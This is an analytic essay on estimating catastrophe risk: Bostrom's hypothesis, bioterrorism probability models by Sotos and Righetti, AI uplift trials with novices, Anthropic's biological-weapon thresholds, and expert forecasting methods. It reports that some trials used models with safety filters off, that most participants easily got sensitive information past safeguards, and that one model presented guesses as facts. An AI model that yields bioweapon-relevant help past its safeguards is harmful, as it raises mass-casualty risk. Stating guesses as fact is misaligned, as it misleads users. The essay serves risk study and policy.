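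Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the way the world is governed changes. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers the present world vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people have a very wide range of motives.

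Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 attackers, and stopping 99% of them would leave 80. Other technologies could cause societal breakdown without malicious individuals. A weapon might give an advantage to whichever state struck first, or a technology might lead millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

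Bostrom discusses two remedies. One is much stronger global governance, and the other is policing that could stop almost any individual in time, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. He does not claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody can be confident it is false.

Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about whether advances in biology will enable small groups to cause extreme harm. Some point to persistent technical obstacles. Aum's failed programme in the 1990s supports their view, but a single case from that decade is little evidence about the tools of later ones.

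Another objection is that Bostrom's remedy could itself be a catastrophe. He acknowledges the danger of tyranny. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how governments could adopt universal surveillance after an attack, out of real concern for security, and authoritarians could later take it over. Anyone weighing the remedy would need to compare the chance of that outcome with the chance of a black ball, and there is no reliable estimate of either.

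David Manheim proposed a variation, the "fragile world hypothesis", in 2020. He argues that growing complexity may make societies so fragile that a combination of ordinary failures could bring them down. Watching individuals would do little to prevent that.

### Lone actors or institutions

The urn also leaves out the governments and companies that decide which technologies to fund, so invention looks like a matter of luck. In the 2021 article "Agents of Doom", Luke Kemp argues that a few powerful institutions create most of the risk. As FJehn summarises the argument, nobody can build a nuclear arsenal in a backyard, and one person's way of life hardly affects the climate. Armed forces, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms do not want a catastrophe, but competition and profit lead them to accept risks that fall on everyone else.

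Kallenborn and Ackerman's study of terrorism supports part of this view. They conclude that terrorists' ambitions have far exceeded their abilities, and that the chance of terrorism causing human extinction or a global collapse is extremely low in the near to medium term. Using a numerical model of biological attacks, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson also find more danger from the few powerful actors than from the many weak ones.

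Kemp makes a strong case about who has the means to cause societal breakdown today. The argument is weaker as an estimate of probability, because an institution with enormous destructive power may be very unlikely to use it, given its safeguards and what it has to lose. Torres accepts that both approaches are needed and proposes combining them.

Some individuals already combine the two kinds of danger. Ivins, if he was guilty, acted alone but got his materials and skill from a government laboratory. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent heads of state, such as Hitler and Stalin, caused some of the worst harm in history. They proposed studying how to detect traits such as psychopathy and sadism, and how to keep people who have them out of power. High-security laboratories already screen their staff, but the United States has no comparable test for the president, who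 can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

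## Counting people who are both able and willing

Few past attackers have had both the skill and the desire to cause a catastrophe. Some researchers try to estimate how often the two will coincide by multiplying the number of people who have the skill by the chance that a given one of them will act.

An early version of this argument came from astronomy, as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found any sign of another civilisation when planets are so common. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately learn to engineer its own biology, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) expressed a similar idea as a formula.

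### Sotos's two numbers

Let *E* be the number of people able to make a pathogen that would end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so for *y* years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

This is the survival formula for natural extinction again, with one factor for each person in each year. For small values of *P* it is very nearly e^(−EPy), which falls to one half when EPy is 0.69. The median survival time in years is therefore about

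0.7/(EP)

Sotos approximated *E* by the number of people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000. The result then depends entirely on *P*.

| Chance that one person acts in a year | Median survival of civilisation |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3.9 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3,900 years |

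Sotos concluded that civilisation would probably last decades to centuries even on optimistic assumptions. The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median lifetime, so after 80 of them only about one in 10²⁴ would remain, which would explain why we have not detected any others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) repeats the calculation for a smaller group of 2,755 capable actors. With a *P* of one in a million, the median lifetime is 251 years.

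The top row of the table looks doubtful. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation every year from 2008 to 2025, civilisation would have had only a 4% chance of surviving those 18 years. At 1 in 10 million, the chance would have been 72%, so our survival so far is little help in choosing among the lower values, which determine whether civilisation can expect to last a few decades or a few thousand years.

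The formula counts every attempt as a success. Most past attempts have failed, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases did. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a rate of one attempt per 10 million people a year would give a median time to the first success of 39,000 years instead of 39.

Publishing is also weak evidence of ability. A paper in genetics may have a dozen authors, some of whom contributed only statistics or samples. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that laboratory biology resembles a trade, historically learned through something like an apprenticeship. Someone with written instructions may therefore still be unable to carry them out. The count does leave out skilled people who never publish, such as many technicians and company scientists. But nobody has shown that even one person could make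 a pathogen that would end civilisation, so the true value of *E* may be zero today. It could also rise as the skills spread, which a fixed value does not reflect.

### Righetti's six factors

A later model splits these two numbers into smaller pieces and aims at a less extreme event. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the chance that a lone actor starts an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory. An epidemic here means at least 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies six factors:

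number of people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths

The number of people includes only those with enough money to make an attempt. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of that group who would also get past real-world obstacles, including the police. Intent is the chance that a person spends at least a month of a given year on such an attempt, and escalation is the chance that a release leads to an epidemic. The last factor is the average number of deaths in such an epidemic.

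The evidence is best for the number of people. About 2,600 Americans a year receive a PhD in a relevant kind of laboratory biology. Righetti multiplied this by 16 years, having discounted older graduates because they were fewer and their skills may have become dated. He then multiplied by 60%, the share who might have enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gave 87,000, which he rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. The result is close to Sotos's 180,000, but Righetti does not assume that everyone counted is capable.

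Experts disagreed strongly about the chance of success in the laboratory. An earlier panel of 12 gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. A larger survey of experts and forecasters implied 11% for biologists with PhDs and 1% for science graduates. As a rough check, Righetti used error rates in surgery and other skilled work to estimate 13% for the more skilled group and 0.02% for the less skilled. He settled on 20% and 1%, which allow for people giving up. He assumed that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles, and compared this with how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

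For escalation, he relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He estimated a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. These multiply to 16%, which he rounded up to 20%.

### Multiplying the baseline

The table gives the values from the report's summary for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field, and everyone else with enough money.

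| | Biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.013% |

For the biologists, the multiplication is

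150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 = 0.0012

The three groups together come to about 0.17% a year. At that rate, each biologist has about a 1 in 125 million chance of starting an epidemic in a given year, which is within the range Sotos considered.

The report's summary tables describe the operational figure as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body defines it as a success rate and explains why biologists should have the higher one. The body must be right. Taking the tables' label literally would leave the total at 0.17% but cut the biologists' share of the risk from 70% to 36%. The report also gives 26%, 33% and 50% in different places for the other two groups, but the total stays between 0.16% and 0.20% whichever is used.

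Righetti gave each factor a range instead of a single number, drew 100,000 random combinations and reported the median result, 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. The simple product is close to this median partly by luck, because two differences between the methods have opposite effects.

Some of the published values are higher than the medians of their ranges. For laboratory success among science graduates, Righetti gave 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 4%. The curves he used are lopsided, with medians near the geometric middle of the range:

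√(0.1% × 4%) = 0.6%

Similar gaps in the other factors explain why the biologists' annual chance of carrying out an attack, before escalation, is 0.6% in the simple product but has a median of 0.35% in his results.

Adding up the groups has the opposite effect. Righetti's medians for an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups. These sum to 0.5%, but his median for all the groups together is 1%. Suppose, for example, that each of three groups has an independent one-in-three chance of posing a risk of 1% a year and otherwise poses none. The median for each group is zero, but there is a 70% chance that at least one is dangerous, so the median for the total is 1%.

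A median can also be the wrong number to use. Someone unsure of the annual probability should act on the average of the values she considers possible, which is higher than the median when the distribution has a long tail of high values. If the simulated results follow a log-normal curve, their average is about 0.35% a year, more than twice the headline figure. The gap is wider for deaths. Righetti's median is 2,000 a year, with an interval of 146 to 35,000, and on the same assumption the average would be about 8,000 a year.

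The model counts any epidemic with 10,000 deaths, so none of this gives the chance of a global catastrophe. If the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted to natural epidemics also applied here, epidemics 10,000 times as deadly would be about 690 times as rare. A lone actor would then kill 100 million people about once in 460,000 years. But an engineered virus might not follow that curve.

### Why a few specialists outweigh millions of others

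Biologists with PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for 70% of the baseline risk. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) similarly found that a few powerful actors posed more risk than weaker ones when an attack required several independent steps. As the number of steps fell, weaker actors quickly became the greater risk.

Suppose 1,000 skilled people have a 90% chance of getting through each step and a million unskilled people have a 10% chance. If everyone tried, the successes would be as follows.

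| Steps | Skilled people who succeed | Unskilled people who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 656 | 100 |
| 6 | 531 | 1 |

Removing two steps from a six-step task makes little difference to the number of successes in the skilled group but multiplies it by a hundred in the unskilled group. A tool that makes the steps easier has much the same effect. The example assumes that everyone tries, but the number of people who would try is the hardest part of the calculation.

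### Estimating intent

Nobody has counted the people who spend a month trying to cause an epidemic, so Righetti looked for comparable behaviour that someone has counted.

| Comparison | Rate per million people a year | How he treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates known to have pursued biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 0.01 | Roughly right |
| Plots to kill US presidents since 1945 | 0.1 in the main text, 0.002 in the appendix | Roughly right |
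| People with relevant extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share who act violently on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Too low |
| Answers in the larger survey | About 10 for biologists, 0.1 for non-experts | Too high |

The first rate comes from a database of 13 such cases involving lone actors. Among those whose education is known, at least half had a degree, so Righetti assumed six or seven cases among 21 million people over 30 years. He did not base his best guess on the survey answers because some implied absurd numbers. Two respondents thought one person in 1,000 would make a serious attempt in a single year.

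The main text and the appendix give different rates for presidential plots, and the appendix is correct. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one per 400 million. The United States had an average of about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years, or some 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots come to about one per 400 million. The rate in the main text is therefore more than 30 times too high.

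The model's final values for intent seem to be based more on the higher figure. They are 0.3 per million for biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The appendix instead ends with a best guess of one in a billion for a given person, or 0.001 per million. That is 30 times lower than the value for science graduates and below the main text's range for them. If intent were 30 times lower in every group, the chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.17% a year to 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000.

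The higher values also predict many more attempts than the 13 in the database. Applied to everyone in the three groups, they imply 2.6 a year worldwide, or about 80 in three decades. Some of the difference could be attempts that went unrecorded, because police don't publicise every case and people who give up early leave few traces. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year there probably intend to use it.

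Intent could also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Heavy news coverage of one biological attack might inspire others, and a rate averaged over 30 years would not show such a sudden rise.

Righetti assumed that biologists are ten times as likely as science graduates to intend an attack, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. The suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a specialist, which is consistent with this assumption, but one suspect is weak evidence for a factor of ten. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year. About a quarter of those PhDs are in fields that Righetti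 counts as relevant. Endy adds that biologists inherit a strong cultural prohibition against using their skills as a weapon. If that prohibition is why specialists rarely carry out attacks, it may not restrain people who acquire the skills without joining the profession.

### If AI teaches the novices

Righetti built the model to find out what a test of an AI system's abilities implies for the risk to society. In his main scenario, an AI raises from 1% to 11% the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months. It also helps them plan an attack well enough to satisfy a panel of security specialists. The scenario assumes that nobody has added safeguards. Trials with novices would be needed to find out whether any AI system can help this much.

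He then adjusted the other inputs by judgement, doubling laboratory success to 40% for biologists and raising it tenfold to 1% for everyone else. He also doubled intent in the two less trained groups, because more people may try once they think they could succeed. He left operational success unchanged because he assumed that two effects would cancel. The AI would help with planning, but the people who now reach that stage would be less exceptional than those who could get there without help.

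| | Baseline chance a year | Share of risk | Chance with AI | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs | 0.12% | 70% | 0.24% | 18% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 23% | 0.87% | 63% |
| Everyone else | 0.013% | 8% | 0.26% | 19% |
| Simple product | 0.17% | | 1.4% | |
| Righetti's simulated median | 0.15% | | 1.0% | |

Science graduates are now the dominant group. In the simulation, the number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low intent. The median number of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Using the US government's figure of about $8.75 million per life, Righetti values the increase at roughly $100 billion a year. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little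 more, to 1.3%, but the deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

Nearly half of the increase in the main scenario comes from assuming that intent doubles. If intent stayed at its baseline values, the simple product would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. A trial can measure how much an AI improves people's laboratory work, but not how many more people would want to attack. Righetti shows how strongly ability and intent interact. If 10% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the model would give fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. If one in a million of them also tried each year, it would give more than 100,000.

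The model leaves out states and organised groups, which Righetti says need a separate analysis. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies' focus on a lone terrorist with a virus has left those other threats "dangerously under-examined" (quoted by Mauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). An AI that helps novices might help such groups too, so a small figure for lone actors does not mean that the total risk from biological weapons is small.

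### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on the review and paid the specialists $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each. The reviewers gave a low and a high value for each factor, saw what their answers implied, and could then give a final estimate that differed from the model's. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their answers.

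| | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic a year, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Chance of an epidemic a year, with AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own, which tends to pull answers towards his figures. He acknowledges this and sees the review as a complement to the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen his numbers. The table also hides disagreement among the reviewers because it shows the medians of their individual ranges. For several factors, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

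The specialists expected AI to add far fewer capable people than Righetti did. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone actor, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people thought. They also disagreed about intent. Several argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to violence because they tend to be better off, and others argued the opposite.

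Some reviewers objected to the method itself. Five doubted that operational success was useful to estimate separately, and one of them thought it was too closely tied to laboratory success. Righetti had warned the reviewers that splitting an event into many stages can make the estimate too low, because people forget that anyone who has passed the early stages is unusually capable. Another reviewer thought the process would compound any errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

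## Experiments on how much AI helps novices

Righetti's reviewers disagreed about how many more people could make a virus with help from AI. Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole pandemic, but they can test this one step by comparing how well untrained people do in a laboratory with and without an AI model.

An uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with little experience and assign them at random to two groups, so that neither group is likely to start out much more able. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The second group's results show how many people would have succeeded without AI. It would be unethical to ask participants to make a dangerous pathogen, so they do harmless work that needs similar skills.

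### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. From June to August 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Each worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

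The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks, in advance, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Chance of a result this good for AI if AI made no difference |
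|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 76% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 5.9% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 2.5% |

The 95% interval for the first ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

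The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks, but only the result for growing cells came close to statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The result in the last row of the table is significant at the usual 5% level, but it is weaker evidence because it leaves out everyone who dropped out or often missed sessions, and AI may have affected who stayed.

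Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but not finish. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

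### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. Only nine participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

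The result still counts against a very large effect. The same counts give a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had assumed a rise of 10 points among science graduates in his main scenario. Mid-2025 models probably did not help people like the trial's participants that much within eight weeks, although his scenario allows three months.

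Some participants made poor use of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This preference fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by watching and doing.

Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task that begins with choices people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to complete the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, not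 21%. The rate could be lower for the other participants, since people who chose well may have been more careful in general.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but the study did not measure it, because no novices worked in a laboratory with those models. In November 2026 the researchers still described such trials as something for the future.

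### Written tests and planning exercises

Written tests had suggested that AI would help much more. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. By September 2026, Anthropic's models scored 0.55 to 0.59, compared with an average of 0.22 for experts.

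A model that scores below specialists on such a test is unlikely to coach novices well, and METR notes that companies used to rely on low scores to help rule out risks. A high score means the risk can't be ruled out this way, but it doesn't show that a novice could put the knowledge to use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Another weakness is that test questions tend to be less ambiguous than real laboratory results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw laboratory data, partly because older tests may miss this ambiguity.

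*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people worked on biology problems entirely on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices using mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

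With models of about the same age, the uplift was 4.2 on a screen and 1.4 in a laboratory, which suggests that much of the help does not carry over to physical work. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one measures correct answers and the other measures completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues also had only 57 participants.

Earlier trials had asked people only to plan an attack. In an exercise that RAND published in 2024, 36 people wrote such plans with or without the AI models of the time. One model slightly lowered the scores and another slightly raised them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals also hindered participants. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days for a similar task, using a version of Claude without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift was notable and contributed to stricter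 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no human uplift trials from six other developers.

### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

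Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company found that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier, and shared several of its weaknesses.

Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, and that it was treating the model as if it had, to be cautious. The decision to apply safeguards is sensible, but it shows only that the company can no longer rule out the possibility that novices can now make such weapons.

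The judgement on CB-2 depends heavily on a few people's ratings. Biologists who worked with Mythos 5.1 on imagined attacks gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, which would have meant insights like those of a world-leading specialist. Of three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it zero. The model also made errors of scale and presented guesses as facts. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors more often than others, which may partly explain why novices get less out of AI than its test scores suggest.

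AI may help experts more than novices. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote laboratory plans. Anthropic reported that those who used AI scored 0.64 on average, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 later that year, it said its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

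In November 2026 the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on harmless problems with the model. Graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in the time without the model. The graders' estimates and the participants' answers are opinions about what would have happened without AI, and a comparison group would have been better evidence.

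Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have led to a different one, and doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. That is a fair criticism. A threshold that depends on expert judgement can be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it unless the company states in advance what result would cross it.

### From a trial result to a risk for society

A trial leaves out intent and makes the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were offered pay, a bonus for finishing and a fully equipped laboratory. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. An attacker would have to find the money, equipment and materials, and keep going for months without getting caught. The tasks were also separate and in places simplified, so the nine people who completed the core tasks did not show they could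 carry out a whole project.

Other differences make the trial's results look too reassuring. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker can take longer and use tools that others have built on top of an AI model. METR adds that novices may need time to learn how to use AI well.

Even a large uplift for novices would raise the total risk by a smaller proportion, because other people can cause outbreaks too. In Righetti's baseline, about 30% of the risk comes from people without a PhD in laboratory biology. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core tasks, and multiplying only that 30% by 1.32 would raise the total by about 10%. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reasoned similarly. They thought human-caused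 outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

A trial with novices also leaves out trained biologists, who account for the rest of Righetti's baseline. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It is unclear from this wording whether the scientists meant harm. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

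Safeguards can reduce the risk from a capable model, but how well they work varies between models and over time. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards. Anthropic now offers one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

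Strict safeguards also block harmless science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring sensitive areas such as virology. SecureBio regularly tests models with 542 prompts and found that a model's refusals can change after its release (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). A safety assessment made at launch can therefore go out of date even if the model's abilities stay the same.

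Trials go out of date quickly. Developers released four new leading models during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading written tests, so money is not the main obstacle. But METR's proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

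## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A laboratory trial can measure how much an AI model helps a novice, but not how likely anyone is to start a pandemic or a nuclear war. Researchers often have to ask people to estimate that probability. The estimates depend on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

### Ways to collect and combine judgements

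The simplest source of an estimate is one informed person, such as President Kennedy, who estimated the chance of war in 1962. A single estimate is quick to obtain, but it doesn't show whether other informed people would agree, and in Kennedy's case they disagreed.

Averaging several people's answers helps when they make different errors, because the high and low guesses partly cancel. It doesn't remove an error they all share. The choice of average also matters a lot for rare events. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.2%, mostly because of the last answer, and the median is 1%. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.4%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros when it compares such averages.

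In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. The organisers usually repeat this once or twice. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest, and reading the reasons can reveal that two people understood a term differently. But people may also move their answers towards the group's average just because they have seen it.

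The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first gives 90% credible intervals for test questions to which the organisers know the answers. If she is well calibrated, about 18 of her ranges for 20 questions should contain the true value. An expert with only eight such ranges is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated person would do that poorly less than once in 10 million tries. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges count for more because their answers are more informative. The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one, but there are no questions with known answers about the end of civilisation.

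Forecasting tournaments test people on many real events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a contest sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The winning team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough money to start with thousands of forecasters so they can pick out the most accurate.

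### Two early sets of estimates

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of people at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2% figure for extinction from an engineered pandemic comes from this poll. The median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 19% from all causes, 5% from AI and 1% from nuclear war. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear war would kill at least a million people was 30%, and that it would kill at least a billion, 10%. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than other specialists do, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

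The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gave his own estimates for a much fuller list of risks. They cover existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, within about a century.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural causes except disease | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
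| Other human-made risks, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

On these figures, human-made risk is more than a thousand times natural risk, but the two estimates rest on very different evidence. Humanity's long record of survival supports the natural figure, which is a tenth of the looser limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from that record. The human-made figures are Ord's judgement after years of study.

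Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that the AI estimate is ambiguous, because it might cover only AI systems that seize power, or also people misusing AI and a gradual transfer of control to machines.

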